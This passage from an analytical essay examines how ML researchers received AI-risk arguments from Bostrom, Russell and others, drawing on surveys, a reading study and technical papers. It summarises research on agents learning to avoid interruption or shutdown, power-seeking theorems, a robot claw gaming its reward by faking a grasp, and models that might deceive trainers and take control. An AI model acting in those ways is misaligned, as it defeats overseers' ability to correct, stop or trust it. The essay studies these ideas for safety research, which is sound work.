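Because Russell's name appeared every time, a constant boost from it would not affect the size of the rise. If 29% would have called the problem very important without his name in 2016 and 48% in 2022, and the name added 10 points each time, the results would be the 39% and 58% that AI Impacts found. The results would be the same if the name had no effect and 39% and 58% would have given that answer without it. The messenger effect could explain part of the rise only if Russell's name had more influence in 2022 than in 2016.

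*Human Compatible* might have affected researchers' views, since it and the fourth edition of the textbook both came out between the first two surveys. But so did GPT-3, a language model far more capable than any available in 2016, and a great deal of new research on AI safety. Many of the 2022 respondents would also have been too junior to take part in 2016. To measure the book's effect, a survey would at least have to ask who had read it, and even then the people who chose to read it might already have been more worried.

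Other questions in the same surveys offer a rough comparison, because they named nobody.

| Question | Argument credited to | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or higher | Russell | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| An intelligence explosion has about an even chance or better | "Some people" | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | Nobody | 49% | 69% | 70% |
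| Median chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level ones | Nobody | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Nobody | 5% | 5% | 5% |

AI Impacts asked ML researchers how likely the intelligence-explosion argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Support for it rose by 3 points between 2016 and 2022, easily small enough to be due to chance, while support for Russell's argument rose by 19 points. A reader could easily conclude that researchers became more receptive to the argument with a respected name on it and ignored the anonymous one.

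Responses to the question about safety research cast doubt on that conclusion. The question named nobody, and the share of respondents who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by 20 points, almost exactly as much as support for Russell's argument. Concern about safety therefore rose generally, and that could explain the whole increase in support for his argument.

A difference in the argument better explains why answers on the intelligence explosion stayed flat. Rapid acceleration is close to the premise that Bostrom relied on but Russell treated only as a possible worst case. ML researchers gave more weight to badly chosen objectives without becoming noticeably more convinced of a fast takeoff. If they did receive *Human Compatible* better than *Superintelligence*, this pattern is some evidence that the argument's content was part of the reason.

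The comparison is only rough, because one question is about whether a problem is important and the other is about whether an argument is correct. ML researchers' answers can depend heavily on wording. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over all occupations only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years.

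The median chance that ML researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome also stayed at 5% throughout, even as they came to see Russell's problem as more important and harder. Russell hoped that specialists would rethink their assumptions, and the higher importance they give the problem doesn't show that they did.

A 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests why an insider's name might help. It asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about AI risk come from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". It would be easier to suspect Bostrom of such a misunderstanding than Russell, who coauthored the field's standard textbook. In 2016, 74 respondents described the main misunderstandings. Seven mentioned the influence of fiction, which critics of *Superintelligence* had also complained about, and five mentioned the expectation of sudden events.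 But AI Impacts didn't ask whose concerns respondents had in mind, and they may have been thinking of the general public.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part. The obvious criticism is that the results exaggerate the field's concern, because people worried about AI are more willing to answer a survey about its future.

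Katja Grace, who leads the series, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that recipients had little chance to self-select in this way. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 whatever their views. About 15% of those who looked at the first questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

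Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal was 9%. Committed worriers can't have produced the 5% figure, because it stays the same when they are excluded.

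This is a good defence of the 5% median, but it doesn't carry over fully to the question about Russell. Percentages are more sensitive to who replies. Suppose the 85% who didn't reply were 10 points less likely than respondents to call his problem very important. The true figure for 2023 would then be

0.15 × 54% + 0.85 × 44% = 45.5%.

Nobody knows whether the real difference is 10 points or zero. But a bias of about the same size in every survey would not change the trend, so the rise since 2016 is more reliable than any single year's figure.

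Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply, and those working in industry 61% as likely. Seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. The shortage of industry researchers matters more for comparing Russell with Bostrom, because industry researchers may see Russell as less of an insider than academics do.

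The invitations also provided a small test of messengers. Some recipients could have recognised the organisers or their institutions as connected with AI safety, but AI Impacts reports that response rates were similar across different logos and affiliations. In the finance paper experiment, by contrast, Vernon Smith's name on the invitation made reviewers noticeably more willing to take part. The two results don't conflict, because a logo is a weaker signal than a Nobel laureate's name and a short paid survey takes less effort than a review.

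### Eight texts and 28 readers

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) came closer to testing the effect of author and style. Gates and Burns recruited about 28 researchers from a random selection of authors at three major ML conferences and had the same group read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking.

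| Place | Author and text | Author's background | Order read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (2022) | ML researcher | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022) | Not an ML researcher | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022) | ML researcher | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* (2021) | ML researcher | 8 |
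| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) | AI researcher | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* (2019) | ML and alignment researcher | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021) | Analyst at a grant-making organisation | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021) | Philosopher | 4 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred texts aimed at an ML audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by ML researchers. This preference fits both a messenger effect and a framing effect. The study can't separate them because the readers could see the authors' names and nobody read the same text under two names.

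The exact ranking is also uncertain. Gates and Burns treated Gates and Bowman as roughly tied, with Schulman and Russell roughly tied behind them. A reader of the study calculated that on liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. If researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The calculation treats the ratings as coming from separate groups, though the same people rated both. Accounting for this would make the test more sensitive, but the gap still wouldn't be significant if the two sets of ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.5.

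Everyone read the pieces in the same order. Russell's essay came first, when readers had nothing to compare it with, and Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's popular essays. Either position could have affected the ratings, and without a second group reading in a different order, there is no way to tell how much.

Despite Russell's reputation, his essay did not come first. It was in the group just behind Steinhardt's on agreement but did less well on informativeness. Readers may have accepted his argument without learning much from it, since the essay was eight years old by then and several of its ideas had become familiar. The researchers, who mostly train neural networks, may also have felt closer to Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman than to Russell.

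Neither the author's standing nor the style explains the whole ranking. Gates would be near the bottom if only standing mattered, but Gates's talk reported what about 100 AI researchers had said about arguments for AI risk, so the audience was hearing its own colleagues' views. If only technical style mattered, Christiano would rank higher, since he gave an overview of alignment research and had helped invent the method later used to train ChatGPT.

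The strength of the claims might explain more. Cotra and Carlsmith, who came seventh and eighth, were perhaps the most direct about catastrophe. Steinhardt, who came first, wrote mainly about how AI systems change as they grow and said little about existential risk. Commenters pointed out that a text could come first by avoiding that subject. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up should have made this clearer. But Gates's own talk is an exception here too, since it discussed alignment and catastrophic risk at length and still came second.

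The written comments included complaints about the messenger (readers wanted to hear from AI researchers), the framing (they disliked philosophical approaches), and the claims themselves (they disliked existential risk or appeals to fear). Readers also asked for empirical evidence and for "realistic" rather than "speculative" arguments. The comments show that at least some ML researchers say openly that they care who is speaking, which critics of *Superintelligence* seldom did in print.

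The complaints about style could also really be about the messenger. One commenter argued that people call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect, and speculative or philosophical when it comes from a stranger. If so, readers who disliked Carlsmith's "philosophical" talk might have found the same words reasonable from Steinhardt. It is just as possible that they respected Carlsmith but found a long argument from premises unpersuasive without data.

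The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, for instance by putting prominent ML researchers' names on Cotra's essay. Gates replied that status did seem important, but that a test was unlikely because it would take energy, time, money and scarce access to researchers. Gates considered the importance of status fairly well established by these results, other people's reports and many anecdotes. The ranking doesn't justify that much confidence, since it would look much the same if only style and claim strength mattered.

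Swapping names would also mean deceiving the readers. AI Impacts could avoid this by giving half its respondents the existing excerpt with Russell's name and the other half the same excerpt with no name. It already varied its wording this way in 2023, when it used two slightly different descriptions of AI safety research and found no significant difference in how much priority respondents thought society should give it. If it had split the 1,322 people who answered the Russell question, a difference of about 5.5 percentage points between the halves would have been statistically significant. This test would measure what Russell's name adds, but not whether Bostrom's name does any harm.

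Gates and Burns didn't ask readers whether any text had changed their minds about existential risk, or check later whether anyone had changed their research. Liking a text is a separate measure of reception. A researcher might enjoy Steinhardt's essays and carry on as before, or be irritated by Carlsmith but keep thinking about his argument.

### Interviews and unfamiliar concepts

In 2022 Gates kept the messenger fixed in a different way, by interviewing 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and putting arguments for AI risk to them one at a time. The researchers split fairly evenly on whether the argument that advanced machines would be misaligned was valid. Common objections, much like those LeCun had made to Russell, were that people would solve such problems in the normal course of development and would test systems before releasing them.

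Gates, who isn't an ML researcher, presented the arguments to all 97 interviewees, and a large share accepted them. So ML researchers can take the central argument seriously without hearing it from an insider, although some may have agreed only to be polite to the interviewer. The interviews can't show whether more would have agreed if Russell had asked the questions.

In *Lessons Learned from Talking to >100 Academics About AI Safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, reported that technical discussion interested people more than alarm did, and that explaining the problem was better received than trying to convert them. Hobbhahn was the speaker each time, so a change of messenger can't explain the differences he noticed, and his report modestly supports a framing effect. However, the report is informal, and he may have saved his technical explanations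 for people who already seemed interested.

Many researchers may have no settled view of either book because they don't know its ideas. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

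Lack of interest could explain that pattern just as well as lack of knowledge, because someone who thinks the danger is absurd has little reason to learn the vocabulary. Some experts may also have known the idea without the name, perhaps from Russell's coffee robot. Even so, instrumental convergence is central to Bostrom's argument, and Russell uses it too. If only about a fifth of experts recognise the term more than a decade after *Superintelligence*, then for much of the field, which author researchers believed may have mattered less than whether they had come across the argument at all.

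## Cases in which credentials and technical style come apart

Bostrom was an outsider who wrote philosophy, and Russell was an insider whose argument had mathematics behind it. Others who warned about AI combined these traits differently. Insiders wrote warnings in plain prose in the 1960s, and since 2016 several researchers with ties to Bostrom's institute or his ideas have turned parts of his argument into technical papers. The public listened to the most eminent of the early insiders, but hardly any research on the problem followed. The technical papers reached the field's main conferences, where those with the most modest claims met the least resistance.

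### Wiener, Good and their critics

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote in the journal *Science* that people were already losing control of the learning machines they made. His example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it.

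Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. If it works much faster than they do, they may understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it. An automatic bottle factory told to maximise production could bankrupt its owner before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points even though the country was destroyed. Wiener concluded that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is Russell's King Midas problem, and Wiener illustrated it with the sorcerer's apprentice, as Russell would in 2014. Wiener also came close to the gorilla problem when he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

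The article has no equations, so it belongs in the cell for insiders who write philosophically. Wiener certainly had the public's attention. Years before the article, TIME's *Science* had described him as a prophet whom hard-headed businessmen listened to. One newspaper headline, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, read "Machines That Think Held Evil". When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might one day get the upper hand, Wiener said there was definitely that danger if people did not take a realistic attitude.

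Arthur Samuel of IBM, who also popularised the term "machine learning", wrote the checkers program. He published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* later in 1960, arguing that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them. But that doesn't answer Wiener, because his bottle factory goes wrong by following its programmer's instructions exactly.

Samuel was just as critical two decades later. In comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and wrote that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. In the same comments, he praised as "level-headed" a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Both texts were by the same eminent author, so Wiener's reputation evidently did not stop Samuel from rejecting a claim he disliked.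 It may still have earned the claim a reply, since *Science* would hardly have given four pages to an unknown with the same fears.

However, Wiener may not have counted as a full insider in AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later said he had wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The young field had partly defined itself against cybernetics. Wiener in 1960 was therefore a little like Russell among deep learning researchers today, eminent but from a neighbouring tradition. Computers were also so limited then that a reader could find Wiener's logic sound and still see no reason to act on it.

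I. J. Good was a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War. His 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better one, and so on. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

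Good's warning consists mostly of that proviso. He opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He spent much of the essay on how a brain might store meaning. Few readers would have taken it as a warning, so AI researchers' long neglect of the control problem after 1965 can't count as a rejection of his warning. His idea of an intelligence explosion had its largest influence decades later, when Bostrom and other outsiders made it central to their case.

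### A theorem from Bostrom's institute

Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and held a doctorate in mathematics. He and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied the practical problem that a machine may learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines a machine that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and proves which common learning methods meet that definition.

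Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside (the numbers are invented). It often rains, and half the time a person overrides the robot's controls and brings it in, so it earns nothing.

| Learning method | How it values going outside | Estimated value | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | By the actions that really follow, including the person's | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Stays indoors |
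| Q-learning | By the best action it could take next | 10 | Goes outside |

The Sarsa robot learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it. The Q-learning robot ignores the interruptions when it estimates values, so it keeps fetching boxes and lets people bring it in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

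The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which the Future of Humanity Institute described in its announcement as one of the most prestigious in machine learning. DeepMind researchers then made safe interruptibility one of their standard test problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a simulated robot can step on a button that disables its off switch. MIRI (2016), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, called the press coverage "often hyperbolic". Gizmodo Australia reminded readers of Bostrom's warnings but found the paper far less apocalyptic, with simple examples such as robots in a factory.

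A link to Bostrom didn't stop specialists from accepting and using technical work. But the paper also carried the name of an insider, Orseau of DeepMind, and readers could use its result without believing that machines will ever threaten anyone. It is only a partial example of technical work by outsiders, and its claim is much smaller than Bostrom's.

### Power-seeking as mathematics

LeCun and Russell had argued in 2019 about the premise of instrumental convergence. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, set out to turn it into a theorem. He explained the project in an interview with Filan (2021) shortly before the paper appeared at NeurIPS. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) presented *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as a way to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected machines to seek power and others who saw no reason for machines to have such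 human instincts.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. In a simple example, a machine has four possible outcomes. One is being switched off, and the machine can reach the other three only if it stays on. If the outcomes have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible orders, and being switched off has the highest value in 6 of them. For the other 18, or three quarters of the possible goals, the best plan is to stay on. With 99 outcomes that require staying on instead of 3, the share would be 99%. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for Markov decision processes with the right symmetries, where the best plans usually keep options open and so avoid being switched off, which closes nearly all of them.

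NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR hide authors' names so that reviewers will judge the text without regard to who wrote it. Reviewers could have found out who wrote this paper, because Turner had posted a version online in December 2019. But they would have found a graduate student and his colleagues rather than Russell, whose textbook they had studied. Turner says an earlier submission drew two very positive reviews and one very negative one, which identified real shortcomings that he then fixed. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 as a spotlight, an honour it gives to a small share of submissions. Turner had decided not to send the argument to LeCun and other sceptics until it had passed peer review, apparently expecting the conference's approval to work as a credential.

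This is probably the best evidence that ML researchers will accept a premise of Bostrom's from people of modest standing when it is stated mathematically. But they accepted less than Bostrom had claimed. Counting all possible goals doesn't show which goals engineers will give a machine, an objection Garfinkel had made to the older arguments. Showing that a machine prefers to stay on also falls far short of showing that it would disempower humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

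Turner later became one of the theorem's harshest critics. In 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the result correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The proof concerns machines that follow the best possible plan for collecting reward. Turner had come to think that training with rewards doesn't usually produce such machines, because a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it without necessarily becoming the machine's goal. LeCun had raised a similar objection in 2019, that a finished system does its task without using the objective it was trained on. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner blames the mistake partly on Bostrom and regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to power-seeking theorems.

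The mathematical form helped get an argument past expert reviewers, though its main author would soon consider that argument irrelevant. The reviewers confirmed that the proof was valid and interesting, but they had no comparable way to check whether its assumptions would hold for future machines.

### The paper ICML called speculative

Richard Ngo tried to translate the whole argument rather than one premise. He had worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and begun a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, so he was partly an outsider. In 2022 he described *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* as a text that "translates previous arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning". The paper therefore comes close to changing the framing while keeping the conclusion that misaligned machines might permanently end human control over the world.

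Ngo's argument, in the version he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, starts from behavior ML researchers had already seen. A simulated claw that people rewarded for grasping a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A language model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French, which suggests that training can produce a goal broader than the task. Ngo and his coauthors infer from such cases that more capable systems could deceive their trainers, acquire far-reaching goals and seek power to achieve them.

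ICML rejected the paper in 2023. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a hostile forum post, quotes Ngo's account of the decision. According to Ngo, the conference allowed position papers but judged the key concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* adds that the reviewers had liked the paper and that a chair overruled them. Both accounts appear to come from the paper's side.

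ICLR published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) early the following year. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann still called it a position paper about hypothetical systems, but they had revised it between the two decisions. The release of GPT-4 had also made such systems seem less hypothetical, and different people judged the paper. Anonymous reviewers often disagree about the same paper, as the low correlation between their scores at the web search conference showed, so the two decisions don't prove that ML researchers changed their minds.

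ICML's stated objection was to the paper's claim and the evidence for it, and the ML vocabulary and examples Ngo had supplied weren't enough to overcome it. Nobody at ICML is reported to have complained about who wrote the paper. Anonymous review should have limited that consideration, although the paper had been online under Ngo's name since August 2022.

The forum post's author would say that the paper's vocabulary only disguised a robot apocalypse. The blogger is fairer and thinks the paper deserved serious academic discussion, but argues that a machine with modest goals would seek only modest power, just as a man who wants to be a good father wants enough money to look after his children, not unlimited money. Ngo and colleagues therefore have to show that training will produce goals broad enough to threaten civilisation, and the blogger thinks their examples of misbehaving robot claws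 and obedient language models don't show that.

ICML has since given position papers a separate track, and dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists work on AI safety in it. In July 2026, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the conference's award for an outstanding position paper with an argument that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship (LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026)). The conference now has more room for arguments without experiments, though this winner is about people misusing alignment today, not machines taking over.

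### *Concrete Problems* and the missing superintelligence

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and nearly all were already building or studying modern ML systems. Their example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it up. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in a factory to an office where they are dangerous. It also has to learn good behaviour from a supervisor who can't check everything it does.

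Amodei and his coauthors treated each of these as a research problem and proposed experiments. They mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence as an extreme scenario, but said researchers could discuss accidents without it and warned that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has thousands of citations, and DeepMind turned several of the problems it describes into gridworld test environments. By 2022 NeurIPS was hosting a *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, with Steinhardt among the organisers, on robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of wider systems. Christiano, Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, each wrote one of the eight texts that Gates and Burns later showed to ML researchers.

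But the paper kept one premise that Bostrom and Russell share, that people specify objectives badly, and left out the loss of human control, so it made neither man's claim. An ML researcher could spend a career on its problems and still think *Superintelligence* absurd. The paper's success is therefore poor evidence that insiders could have persuaded researchers of either book's conclusion by framing it technically.

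| Technical paper | Main danger it describes | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Accidents with badly designed systems | Thousands of citations |
| Orseau and Armstrong | A machine learns to avoid interruption | Accepted, then used as a test problem |
| Turner and colleagues | For most goals, the best plans keep options open | Accepted after an earlier version drew mixed reviews |
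| Ngo and colleagues | People permanently lose control of the world | Rejected as speculative, then accepted elsewhere |

All four papers make their argument in the field's terms, and the ones with stronger claims met more resistance. Four papers are too few to establish a pattern, and the one with the most modest claim was also written by the researchers with the best standing in machine learning. Still, the strength of the claims explains how much resistance each paper met at least as well as credentials do.

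### The other author of the textbook

People who want to show that concern about AI risk is respectable often mention that Russell cowrote the field's standard textbook. His coauthor, Peter Norvig, directed research at Google and later joined Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. If cowriting the textbook is a reason to trust Russell's opinion, it should be an equally good reason to trust Norvig's.

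Norvig has said much less about the danger and has not campaigned as Russell has. He put his name to the textbook's warnings in the 2009 and 2020 editions, and in January 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. According to the headline of Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig*, he thinks the most pressing questions in AI are "human-centered". In a 2023 essay, he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that the most important parts of artificial general intelligence had already been achieved, and that people should discuss who benefits from it and who is harmed. Info-Tech Research Group's podcast episode *AGI Is Here* is billed as explaining why he thinks it "doesn't matter anymore". Someone who expected general AI to cause an imminent catastrophe would probably not talk this way, but Norvig does not deny in any of these statements that people could lose control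 of more capable machines.

This helps explain why sceptics don't cite Norvig against Russell. Norvig has published no rebuttal for them to quote, and the textbook that gives him his authority contains the warning. Sceptics can also quote LeCun, Ng and Brooks, who are eminent. Russell's supporters have little reason to mention a coauthor who is less alarmed than he is.

The omission makes Russell's credential look stronger than it is, because someone can have written the textbook without being as alarmed as Russell. In the earlier example, an insider's warning raised a reader's estimate of the chance of serious danger to 60%. If the reader counts Norvig as an equally eminent insider who stayed silent, her estimate falls to about 52%. If she counts the chapters published under his name as a mild warning, it falls by less or not at all.

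### Whether ML researchers undervalue philosophy

Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, thinks his colleagues are too quick to dismiss arguments like Bostrom's. In his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*, he contrasts an "engineering" and a "philosophy" approach to the risks of future systems. Engineers look at failures in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers reason about very advanced systems in the abstract, using thought experiments such as Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Both conclude that misaligned objectives are an important problem, the engineer because of Facebook's recommendation system and the philosopher because of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. The philosopher is more confident that the problem is serious and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence.

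Steinhardt estimates the median ML researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at roughly zero. He began mostly on the engineering side himself, and he defends philosophy with an engineer's argument. ML systems have repeatedly gained abilities that nobody designed, because researchers made them larger. GPT-3, for example, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt far better than its smaller predecessor could. If past systems changed in kind as they grew, an engineer should expect future ones to do so too, and to fail in some ways that she can't observe in any system she can test today.

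She therefore needs something besides current systems to reason from. She could use people, the only generally intelligent beings available, but a machine may not resemble them. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, adds imagined systems, such as a machine that perfectly optimises its objective. None of the three is reliable alone. He thinks the philosophers make the opposite mistake of underrating experiments, whose results often apply surprisingly well to later systems. In a comment on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guesses that ML researchers give evidence 95% of the weight and philosophy 5% when they make predictions. He would prefer a split closer to 50 to 50, and puts himself at 70 to 30.

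One commenter on the series objected to setting the two approaches against each other, because AI research has always drawn on both. A more serious objection is that discounting speculation is sound scientific practice. An argument with many untested steps can be convincing at each one and still probably be wrong. If a reader gives each of Bostrom's six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. An experiment that confirmed one of them would raise this to about 33%. Turner's thousands of hours show how much work can be wasted on an untested assumption, even when the mathematics is correct. On this view, ICML's complaint about Ngo's paper was an ordinary demand for evidence, and researchers who found Bostrom too philosophical were not simply prejudiced against philosophers.

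I think the objection is a reason to give the concern less weight, but not to dismiss it. A 26% chance of losing control of the future would be an emergency, and even a tenth of that would deserve a research programme. Demanding evidence also works badly for a danger that appears only in systems nobody has built. Wiener recognised this when he pointed out that a machine can't learn nuclear war from experience, because humanity would probably not survive the training.

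ML researchers who applied the discount consistently would apply it to Russell's forecasts about superintelligence as much as to Bostrom's, and also to Steinhardt's thought experiments. Gates and Burns's readers, who preferred Steinhardt's essays to Carlsmith's philosophical talk, may not have been so consistent.
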